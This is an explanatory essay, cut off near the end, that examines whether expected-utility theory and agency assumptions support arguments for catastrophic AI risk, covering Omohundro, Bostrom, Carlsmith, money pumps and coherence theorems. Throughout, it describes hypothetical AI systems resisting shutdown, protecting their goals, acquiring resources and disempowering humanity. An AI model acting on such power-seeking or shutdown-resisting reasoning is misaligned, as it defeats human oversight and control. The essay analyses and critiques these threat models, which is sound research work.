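# Are expected-utility and agency assumptions sound premises for arguments about catastrophic AI risk?

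## What do arguments for catastrophic AI risk assume about rationality and agency?

Since the 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause global harm, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. In the best-known version of the argument, the danger comes from the AI system itself and does not require a malicious or careless user. The system has an aim its designers did not want, and it gathers power at the expense of people because power would help it achieve that aim.

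Two assumptions about the AI system recur in arguments for catastrophic AI risk. One is that its choices will follow expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice in economics. The other is that it will be an agent, roughly a system that picks its actions because of the outcomes it predicts they will have. Writers often move from one assumption to the other without comment, but it matters a good deal which one an argument needs.

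In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments written for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reserve the word "catastrophe" for globally devastating harm or for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. A tragedy such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian does not count. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is concerned with existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He examines how it could come about through disempowerment, in which people permanently lose control to systems they built. Agency matters to his argument because an AI system that works to keep its power would be an adversary, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup. An AI system that does not seek power may do great damage, but Carlsmith finds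 it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it became existential.

### Expected utility, computed or merely apparent

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives the bet's expected monetary value, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Two replacements turn this calculation into the general theory of expected utility.

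Expected utility theory replaces money with utility, a number for how desirable an agent finds an outcome, which need not match its value in money. Suppose the £4 is a traveller's fare for the last bus home. She might give winning a utility of 10, being stranded −20, and declining the bet 0. The bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so she should decline it even though it makes money on average. The theory also replaces the known chances with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, because people rarely know the chances outside casinos. If she suspects that the coin favours tails, she uses her credence in heads instead of 0.5.

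With both changes made, the expected utility of an act *a* is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s\in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

where *S* is the set of ways the world might be, *Cr(s)* is the agent's credence that the world is in state *s*, and *U(s_a)* is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the act for which this sum is highest. The size of the numbers means nothing by itself: double every utility and every choice stays the same.

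The claim that a future AI system will maximise expected utility can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, the system contains a credence function and a utility function, calculates the expected utility of each available act, and chooses the act with the highest. On the weaker reading, the system only behaves as if it did this, whatever happens inside it. Bales uses the weaker reading, reasoning that which one is true makes no difference to predicting behaviour.

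An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, shows how little the weaker reading implies. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget permits. If he succeeds, an observer can always find some price per life that fits his decisions, setting aside options too large for his budget. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and nothing on offer falls in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his record. Yet Robert may find the idea of pricing a life so repugnant that he has never thought of a figure. The price is part of the observer's description of Robert, just as an "as if" utility function is part of an observer's description of a machine.

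### Goals, means and agents

The second assumption uses the older and more familiar terms "final goal" and "instrumental goal". An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Few people want to file one, but most do, because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with nearly everything they do want. The example shows that an agent can pursue an instrumental goal, such as money or survival, without craving it, which talk of power-hungry machines can obscure.

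Definitions of agency differ, but Carlsmith's notion of "agentic planning" is a useful starting point for deciding what has goals in this sense. A system has it if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His paradigm is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go by looking ahead through possible moves, also qualifies. Thermostats, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random do not, because none of them does anything close to planning for the outcomes it causes. Carlsmith requires only that a system come close enough to planning that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner.

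If we know where a traveller wants to go and that she understands how airports work, we can predict that she will look for another flight when hers is cancelled. We don't need to assign her credences or utilities to make this prediction.

### The line that runs through rationality

Histories of the modern argument usually start with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. He claims that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The thesis is therefore about how such systems behave by default.

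Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008, lays out the steps of the argument more plainly than many longer treatments. He claims that a robot built to play chess will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its designers take great care.

He defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. A powerful system could change its own software and hardware. Because an improvement would benefit the system for its whole future, he argues, the system will want to improve itself. But a careless modification that shifted its goals would do damage for just as long, so it will also want to know exactly what its goals are. When goals conflict, the system has to weigh them against each other. A robot that plays both chess and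 checkers, for example, must decide how much to value one game relative to the other, and a utility function is a way to write down that weighting.

Omohundro appeals to what he calls the expected utility theorem, a result from the foundations of economics. He takes this to mean that if an agent does not behave as if it maximises expected utility, others can exploit it, and it will lose resources while gaining nothing it values. Rivals in a market or in nature push an agent to fix only the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A machine that inspects its own design could look for all such weaknesses in advance and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. The limit of that process is the rational agent of economics textbooks. Omohundro concludes that such an agent will protect its utility function and itself, and will acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because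 having more of them helps with nearly every goal.

Omohundro's argument depends less on expected utility than its order of presentation suggests. The chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any system that fits his opening definition and understands this has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without the expected-utility theorem. The argument about resources also starts from goals. A later version, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), derives the resource drives directly from maximising expected utility, but its derivation begins with the observation that most goals require physical and computational resources.

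Expected utility also supports the prediction that self-improving machines will remove their inconsistencies and settle into one stable weighting of everything they care about, and it shapes the claim that they will guard their utility functions. In the talk, Omohundro describes the utility function as something the machine should represent explicitly and keep safe. This is a stronger reading than saying that the machine behaves as if it had a utility function, because a machine that only behaves that way has no explicit function to guard. Such a machine may still resist changes to its goals, but it would do so because it has goals and foresees what a change would do to them.

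The step from the theorem to the prediction has long drawn criticism. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's paper as a forecast, identifies as a key assumption that AI systems will seek to restate their goals as a utility function, and objects that the theorem does not directly imply this. Inconsistent agents are open to loss, but it does not follow that any particular machine will be driven to become consistent. Omohundro himself grants that real agents can be only approximately rational.

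In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky develops the middle part of Omohundro's argument separately. He leaves self-improvement aside and asks why anyone should use expected utility to think about advanced AI. He answers with examples of self-defeating choice, such as a diner whose circular tastes in pizza lead her to pay a penny and end up with the slice she started with. He argues that many theorems have a similar form: if an agent is not defeating its own ends in one respect, an observer can view it as consistent in a corresponding respect. Taken together, they imply that the observer can view the agent as an expected-utility maximiser. Yudkowsky adds that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he thinks a powerful machine may still look consistent to humans, who would be unable to spot its mistakes.

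Bales turns this line of thought into an explicit argument so that he can test it, though he notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. In this argument, agents whose preferences violate certain axioms are exploitable. Highly capable systems will not be exploitable, because people will work hard to make them competent and exploitability gets in the way of competence. Their preferences will therefore satisfy the axioms, and a mathematical result guarantees that such systems behave as if maximising expected utility. He adds a condition missing from the bare argument, which is that knowing this must help people predict what the systems will do.

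Expected utility is indispensable here because it is the argument's conclusion. But that conclusion doesn't by itself establish danger, because the theorems don't fix what an agent values. A machine that cared only about being switched off by noon could be perfectly consistent and would pose very little danger after that. An argument from consistency to catastrophe also needs premises about which goals the machine will have and what those goals give it reason to do.

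### The line that runs through means and ends

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied much of what was missing, largely without appealing to rational consistency. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's cognition, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

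The orthogonality thesis gives us reason to doubt that a clever enough machine would come to share human values. According to the convergence thesis, even a machine with a silly goal, such as counting grains of sand, has reason to acquire resources and remove threats. People are potentially both, so the machine may not stay out of their way.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. Most of his cases require only an agent with this skill and a final goal. If the goal extends some way into the future, and the agent could do more for it by surviving, then the agent has a reason to survive. Bostrom even questions whether capable agents will make themselves fully consistent, so one of the founding statements of the case for AI risk contains an objection to the argument from consistency. According to that argument, a bookmaker can devise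 a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose credences break the rules of probability. Bostrom replies that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses bets as a matter of policy, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent and saves the effort of fixing them.

An expected-utility maximiser does appear in Bostrom's paper, in a footnote about a machine whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. If the machine maximises expected utility, it can use further resources after making them to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check raises the probability of success by a little less than the one before, but the machine keeps checking, and keeps acquiring the means to check, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. A planner that stopped once it was fairly sure of its 32 paperclips would have the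 same goal and reason about means just as well, but would not use more resources to become slightly more certain. In this example, goal pursuit alone determines the direction of the agent's behaviour, while expected-utility maximisation determines how far it goes.

Bales and colleagues point out that neither of Bostrom's theses shows that any machine will have final goals, and they suggest that this assumption may deserve further scrutiny. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) identifies a second gap by splitting the convergence thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things would help agents realise their goals, and the second is that agents will pursue those things. Thorstad observes that many arguments from the first claim to the second treat agents as optimising their goals in something like the expected-utility sense.

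This reasoning implicitly relies on expected utility, but only in part. An agent with several goals needs some way to decide what to do when gaining an advantage for one goal damages another. It could maximise expected utility, but it could also follow fixed rules or habits, or accept any option that is good enough. Anyone who predicts that a machine will act on its reason to seek power is committed to some view about how it weighs that reason against its others, and expected utility has been the most convenient view to adopt.

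### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report assembles the whole case as a sequence of premises, each conditional on the ones before it. He concentrates on systems with three properties. They have advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, strategy or persuasion. They plan, in the sense already given. And they have strategic awareness, which means that the models they plan with represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world ends at the edge of the board. The argument is that by 2070:

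1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build systems with all three properties.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet in use than to build ones that would, but that are still at least superficially attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
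5. Some of this power-seeking will scale to the point of permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

(The date is there to keep the stakes vivid. Carlsmith says that the main arguments do not depend on it.)

Carlsmith deliberately leaves expected utility out of the steps of his argument, stating that he aims to avoid relying on models of utility maximisation. The planners he describes need not contain an explicit objective function, and it need not be helpful to understand them as maximising expected utility. Their objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same across circumstances. They may plan only on some occasions, such as when somebody gives them a task.

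The first four steps, by contrast, rely on goal pursuit. Planning is one of the three properties that define the systems in question. The prediction that these systems will seek power then rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system that plans and understands what power is useful for will often find that power serves its objectives. Carlsmith names muddiness about agency and related concepts as one of his top candidates for how arguments of this type might mislead. He considers restating the case with less talk of agents and objectives, in terms of how trained systems might behave in unfamiliar conditions, but thinks it is strongest when it relies on the expectation that something like planning will develop.

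A fair amount of the argument doesn't depend on assumptions about expected utility or agency. It depends instead on whether machines will outperform people at tasks like hacking or engineering, whether companies and governments would deploy a risky system under competitive pressure, and whether losing control would amount to an existential catastrophe, which is a question of value. If AI systems do seek power, their success depends on how capable they are and how well people correct them. Bales and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems might end up with a lot of power. The systems might be very capable, or there might be very many of them, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand them power because they are useful, as when a military lets AI run its drones, and in that case the AI need not have sought power.

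Restatements of the argument can introduce stricter requirements that are easy to miss. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) condenses Carlsmith's case into fewer steps and lists among its preconditions goal-directedness, defined as pursuing goals consistently over long periods. Carlsmith's argument does not require this of planners, so evidence that current systems fall short of Hadshar's definition would not settle whether they meet Carlsmith's.

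### Two assumptions that come apart

Carlsmith could drop the assumption about expected utility and keep the one about planning because neither implies the other. A small example in each direction is enough to show this.

Imagine a delivery robot that prefers an early delivery to a late one, and a late delivery to injuring a pedestrian. It consults maps, compares routes and replans when a road closes, so it counts as a planner on any ordinary understanding. It also follows a strict rule: it takes a certain late delivery over any route that offers a chance of arriving early together with some risk of an injury, however tiny the risk. Call the outcomes *A* (early), *B* (late) and *C* (injury), and let *p* be the probability of *A* on the risky route. For an expected-utility maximiser to choose this way, the utilities would have to satisfy

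$$U(B) > p\,U(A) + (1-p)\,U(C) \quad \text{for every } p<1.$$

As *p* approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches *U(A)*, so *U(B)* must be at least as great as *U(A)*. But the robot prefers *A* to *B*, which requires *U(A)* to be greater than *U(B)*. No utility function can meet both requirements. Bales discusses preferences with this structure. Whether such preferences make an agent worse off is a separate question, and the robot plans its routes whether or not they do.

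AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function that ranks that history above all others. Even Carlsmith's robot that twitches at random perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it made yesterday and 0 to every other sequence. But treating the robot as an agent with plans would not help anyone predict tomorrow's twitches.

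Evidence about one assumption therefore does not transfer to the other. Proof that every capable system must have consistent preferences would not show that any of them makes plans about the world. Nor would finding that AI systems choose inconsistently between gambles show that they lack goals, since people also choose inconsistently, yet some have sought and gained power.

### Expected utility as advice to people

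Expected utility also enters these debates as a way for people to weigh the risk, apart from any claim about how machines choose. Bales and colleagues report that some theorists think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but still worth taking seriously, because people should understand even small chances of disaster and reduce them where possible. A natural way to defend this view is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths it would cause. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives.

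That sum is a proposal about how people should decide what to do. Someone can accept it while believing that no AI system will ever resemble a maximiser of anything. It is also possible to be certain that advanced AI will maximise expected utility but reject the sum as a guide to policy, perhaps out of distrust for tiny probabilities attached to enormous stakes. In the opening of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky offers reasons to use expected utility both for making good human decisions and for reasoning about advanced AI. Critics who ask whether expected utility is a sound premise in the case for catastrophic risk are questioning its use as a model of AI systems.

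### The chain of inferences

Put in order, with Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's concern for consistency feeding into Bostrom's and Carlsmith's concern with goals, the full case makes the following inferences:

- Capable AI systems will avoid choices that guarantee them a loss by their own preferences.
- A system that avoids such choices must behave as an expected-utility maximiser, which requires among other things that its preferences have no gaps.
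- Knowing that a system behaves this way tells people something about what it will do, and in particular that it will steer towards outcomes in the world.
- Whether or not consistency leads there, design or training will produce systems that plan in pursuit of goals, some of which people did not intend.
- Most such goals give an agent reason to seek power.
- Some agents will act on that reason strongly enough, and successfully enough, to disempower humanity for good.

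If the inferences about consistency fail, a defender of the case can still argue from goals alone, using the claim about design and training. If that claim also fails, any remaining danger must come from something other than the machine's own goals.

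## Must a system that avoids sure losses maximise expected utility?

Bales's version of the coherence argument has three premises. The first is that advanced AI will not be exploitable. The second is that there is an exploitability argument for each axiom of expected-utility theory, showing that an agent that violates the axiom will accept a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. The third is that calling the AI an expected-utility maximiser helps people predict it.

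Whether advanced AI will be exploitable depends on how developers build and select it. The predictions' usefulness depends on how much behaviour the theory rules out. The claim about the axioms belongs to decision theory, so people can check it before anyone builds advanced AI.

### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern preferences between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes: leaving the umbrella at home might mean a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. Write $X \succ Y$ if the agent strictly prefers *X* to *Y*, $X \sim Y$ if it is indifferent, and $X \succeq Y$ if one or the other holds. Write $pX+(1-p)Z$ for a lottery that yields *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise. The four axioms are:

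- Completeness: for all *X* and *Y*, $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$. The agent can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$. Preference behaves like "at least as tall as".
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pX+(1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX+(1-q)Z$. The agent will risk the worst prospect for a good enough chance of the best one, but not for a poor enough chance.
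- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX+(1-p)Z \succ pY+(1-p)Z$ for every *Z* and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both options leaves the preference as it was.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *U* such that, for all prospects *X* and *Y*,

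$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,U(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome *o* in prospect *X*.

The theorem implies that an agent whose preferences violate an axiom does not maximise expected utility. Because the theorem does not concern trades or losses, it doesn't imply that the agent loses anything by violating the axiom. Money-pump arguments have to show that loss separately for each axiom.

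### Paying for a job already in hand

The best-known money pump exploits cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates it with a university appointment in 1955. A candidate can have contract A, a full professorship at $5,000; contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500; or contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary matters more to her than the difference in rank.

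She starts with A. The dean, who knows her preferences, lets her swap A for C if she pays him $20. For another $20 he swaps C for B, and for another $20 he swaps B for A. She agrees each time because she prefers the new contract. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

A candidate who foresees the whole scheme will avoid the loss. She pays $20 to swap A for C, which she prefers, and then declines B. She knows that once she held B she would pay to return to A, leaving her with A and $60 less, and she would rather keep C. Gustafsson concedes that foresight blocks this version. He also holds that a money pump is compelling only if the victim knows every offer in advance, since losing money to someone better informed does not show that the victim's preferences are bad.

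His solution is to put the payment first. The candidate holds A, and the dean asks for $20 to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap her A for C, also at no charge. Working backwards, she sees that she would accept the last offer, so when he offers B she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B. She prefers A less $20 to B, so she pays, although she could have kept both A and the money by refusing all three offers. If small sums never change her ranking of the contracts, a longer version of the scheme costs her more than a million dollars.

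This is a strong argument against cycles, but transitivity rules out more than cycles. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump does not cover the other violations. Suppose a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. She is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her preferences violate transitivity, yet they contain no cycle of strict preferences for the dean to exploit.

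Gustafsson builds one out of gambles. Suppose a random draw decides which of three events occurs, and each gamble pays out in coffee:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Compared with gamble 2, gamble 1 gives her a cup she prefers if event 1 occurs and a cup she likes equally well otherwise. So she should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, which is a strict cycle. The argument now needs the dominance principle that an option is better if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some event. Few people would reject that. The argument also needs completeness, which Gustafsson assumes when he extends the pump from cycles to full transitivity.

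### Independence and the temptation to swap

Many people violate independence in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. They choose $1 million for certain over a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also choose a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the outcome of an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

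No utility function fits both answers. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of $1 million is 1 and that of $5 million is *u*, then taking the certain million requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10*u*, so *u* must be below 1.1. But taking the 10 per cent chance of $5 million requires 0.10*u* > 0.11, so *u* must be above 1.1.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends these preferences with an alternative to expected utility. Her agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted value of a gamble is

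$$U(x_1) + r\big(P(x_2 \text{ or } x_3)\big)\,[U(x_2)-U(x_1)] + r\big(P(x_3)\big)\,[U(x_3)-U(x_2)].$$

If *r(p)* = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use *r(p)* = *p*², which gives less weight to improvements that are less than certain. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2, the certain million is worth 1 and the alternative lottery is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the agent takes the million. In the other choice, the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent takes the $5 million gamble, and both choices match those Allais described.

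The pump for independence works against this agent. Suppose it holds a certain $1 million, and a dealer tells it that he will leave if it pays him $100. If it refuses, he will draw a ball that has an 11 per cent chance of being red, and if the ball is red he will offer to swap the million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent can predict that it would accept the swap, which would then be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the million. Refusing to pay therefore gives it a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, which is the lottery worth 0.9901. A certain $999,900 is worth only slightly less than 1, so the agent pays the $100. If it had refused both the payment and the swap, it would have been $100 richer whatever the colour of the ball.

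Gustafsson's general version has the same structure. It relies on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that the right choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on earlier plans or options it has passed up. The agent loses $100 because it expects to decide afresh when the red ball appears.

### Agents that stick to a plan

An agent could instead compare whole plans at the start, see that refusing both offers is worth 1 and that the other plans are worth less, and then stick to refusing without reconsidering, even if the ball is red. Philosophers call this resolute choice. An agent with cyclic preferences could also do this by resolving to refuse everything the dean offers.

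Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this reply and rejects them all. If the agent sticks to its plan while preferring, all things considered, to swap, he argues that it is choosing irrationally at that moment. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it avoids the sure loss only by giving up the preferences that the argument criticises. If adopting the plan makes the swap impossible, the agent had a way to bind itself that was not among its options in the original problem. And if the agent simply cares about keeping to plans, Gustafsson replies that a past decision gives it no reason to act once the reasons for that decision no longer hold.

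This is a persuasive case against the agent's rationality, though philosophers who defend resolute choice would contest it. It is much weaker as a prediction about machines. Bales notes that the literature on money pumps is about irrationality, whereas his question is how AI systems will behave. An engineer could write a program that ranks whole plans by Buchak's formula and carries out the best one without reopening the question. Such a program would never plan to pay the dealer, because Buchak's theory never ranks a plan above one that leaves the agent richer in every case. Gustafsson observes that she accepts a dominance principle stronger than the ones his pumps for independence require. The program violates independence, since it gives Allais's answers, yet it avoids the sure loss. It needs to know the offers in advance, but the victim of the pump is already assumed to know them.

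So the money pump for independence works against an agent that reconsiders at every step and expects to do so. Many AI systems may plan this way, but that claim needs its own support.

### A penny for an ever smaller risk

Bales thinks the premise about exploitability fails most clearly for continuity. The delivery robot that prefers a certain late delivery to any risk of injuring a pedestrian, however slight, violates this axiom. Suppose it is on a fast route with a 10 per cent risk of an injury, and a one-penny toll would remove the risk without slowing it down. The robot prefers arriving early and a penny poorer to arriving late, and it prefers arriving late to running the risk, so it pays. It would also pay a penny to remove a 1 per cent risk, or even a risk of one in a billion, although the benefit shrinks towards nothing as the risk gets smaller.

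Without the toll, the robot might have injured somebody, so it is not paying for something it could have had for free, even though the toll looks like poor value. Bales calls such an agent "quasi-exploitable" and concludes that no exploitability argument supports continuity. Gustafsson, who defends the axiom, agrees that his own case for it is only "almost" a money pump. He also relies on the principle that a rational agent does not pay a fixed amount when the chance of getting anything in return is arbitrarily small.

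Gustafsson also describes a decision rule called stochastic leximin, under which an agent picks whichever prospect has the lower probability of the worst outcome and looks at the next-worst outcome only to break a tie. If the agent's ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, this rule satisfies every axiom except continuity, and nobody can pump the agent into a sure loss. An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility, even if the money-pump arguments for the other axioms succeed.

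Bales considers three ways to rescue a version of the argument. The first is to claim that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation as well. He doubts this, because a system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. Such a system need not be easy to swindle. If someone promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the promise was a lie and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere. The second is to use a theory without continuity, and the third is to assume the axiom openly because it keeps the model simple. Bales takes the third seriously, but assuming continuity for convenience gives no reason to think that an AI system will satisfy it.

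A defender of expected utility might reply that the damage is limited, and this reply has some merit. In mathematical models, an agent that violates only the continuity axiom can still weigh outcomes by their probabilities within tiers of value, with higher tiers always taking priority.

### What the cited theorems prove

Many defenders of the coherence argument appeal to a family of "coherence theorems" rather than going through the axioms one by one. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, introduces the idea with Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who wastes a lot of money on taxis. According to the entry, such theorems broadly establish that an agent whose behaviour does not fit any consistent ordering of preferences must be following a dominated strategy.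 A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI risk cite. In *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), he claims that none of them establishes what the argument needs, which is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. On his account, they prove the following:

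| Theorem | Subject | Result | Bearing on dominated strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences, with probabilities given | Preferences that satisfy the axioms fit expected utility | None |
| Savage | Preferences, with no probabilities given | Preferences that satisfy the axioms yield both probabilities and utilities | None |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences, under different axioms | Preferences that satisfy the axioms fit expected utility | None |
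| Dutch book | Credences and how an agent updates them | Some set of bets guarantees a loss if credences break the rules of probability, or if the agent updates by a rule other than conditionalisation | Direct, but with no constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief | Degrees of belief that satisfy the axioms behave like probabilities | None |
| Complete class | Policies for acting on observations | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances | Direct, but only for complete and transitive preferences |

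The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that it must. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, which are half of what the coherence argument is supposed to prove.

The theorem also assumes that an agent values random policies at their expected utility. Suppose a street trader can stock umbrellas, which earn her 10 units of utility if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, or sunglasses, which earn 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. She can also stay at home, which is worth 4 either way. Neither kind of stock dominates staying at home, since each does worse in one kind of weather. Yet staying at home never maximises expected utility, because whatever probability she gives to rain, at least one kind of stock has an expected utility of 5 or more. The theorem still holds because it counts random policies as options. If she tosses a coin to decide what to stock,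 her expected utility is 5 in either weather, which is better than staying at home. But this comparison already values the coin toss at its expected utility, and a trader who weighted risks as Buchak's agent does could reject it. The theorem can show how an agent that already uses expected utility for known chances should treat unknown ones, but it doesn't derive expected utility from the avoidance of loss.

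Thornley finds a similar gap in a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he thinks is the source of the idea. Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity, and mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity.

### Is the definition too narrow?

Commenters on Thornley's post objected that he had defined "coherence theorem" so strictly that no theorem could qualify. They argued that every theorem has assumptions and that a plain-English summary can't list them all. On a looser and more natural definition, a coherence theorem is any result that links avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency.

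One commenter proved a small theorem of this kind. Suppose that for any two possible worlds there is a sum the agent would pay to move from one to the other, negative if it would demand payment. Suppose also that its payments never add up to more than zero on a round trip. Then if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out cycles without showing that the agent must maximise expected utility. The commenter agreed that the theorem assumes completeness, because it assigns a price to every move.

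Coherence theorems exist if the term covers results like this one, but these results do not supply the premise that the argument needs, so the dispute about the term is not very important. Thornley's substantive claim about the six cited theorems holds up.

A more ambitious reply treats the theorems as collective evidence. Yudkowsky compares them to spotlights that all point at the same mathematical structure, and notes that no rival to expected utility has a similar set of theorems behind it. This gives some reason to use expected utility as a first model of a capable agent, particularly since control theory, game theory and machine learning theory have built so much on it. But the theorems are less independent than this comparison suggests. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey, as well as the complete class theorem, all assume that preferences are complete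 and transitive, so their agreement is no evidence for either property.

### A theorem without trades

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, try to show that coherence has real content even when nobody is offering trades. They consider a machine that moves from state to state, where the current state and the machine's action completely determine the next state. Only the state at the final time has value. The value of an earlier state is the best that the machine can still achieve from it:

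$$V(S,t)=\max_{S' \text{ reachable from } S} V(S',t+1).$$

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose that at some time the machine could reach either *A* or *B* from two different positions, and that it picks *A* from one and *B* from the other. If both choices are optimal, *A* and *B* must have equal value, and so must the final states they lead to. When inconsistent choices like these link all the final states, the policy is optimal only if the machine values every final state equally. Wentworth and Lorell prove that such policies exist, and that any other policy can be optimal for a machine that values some final states more than others.

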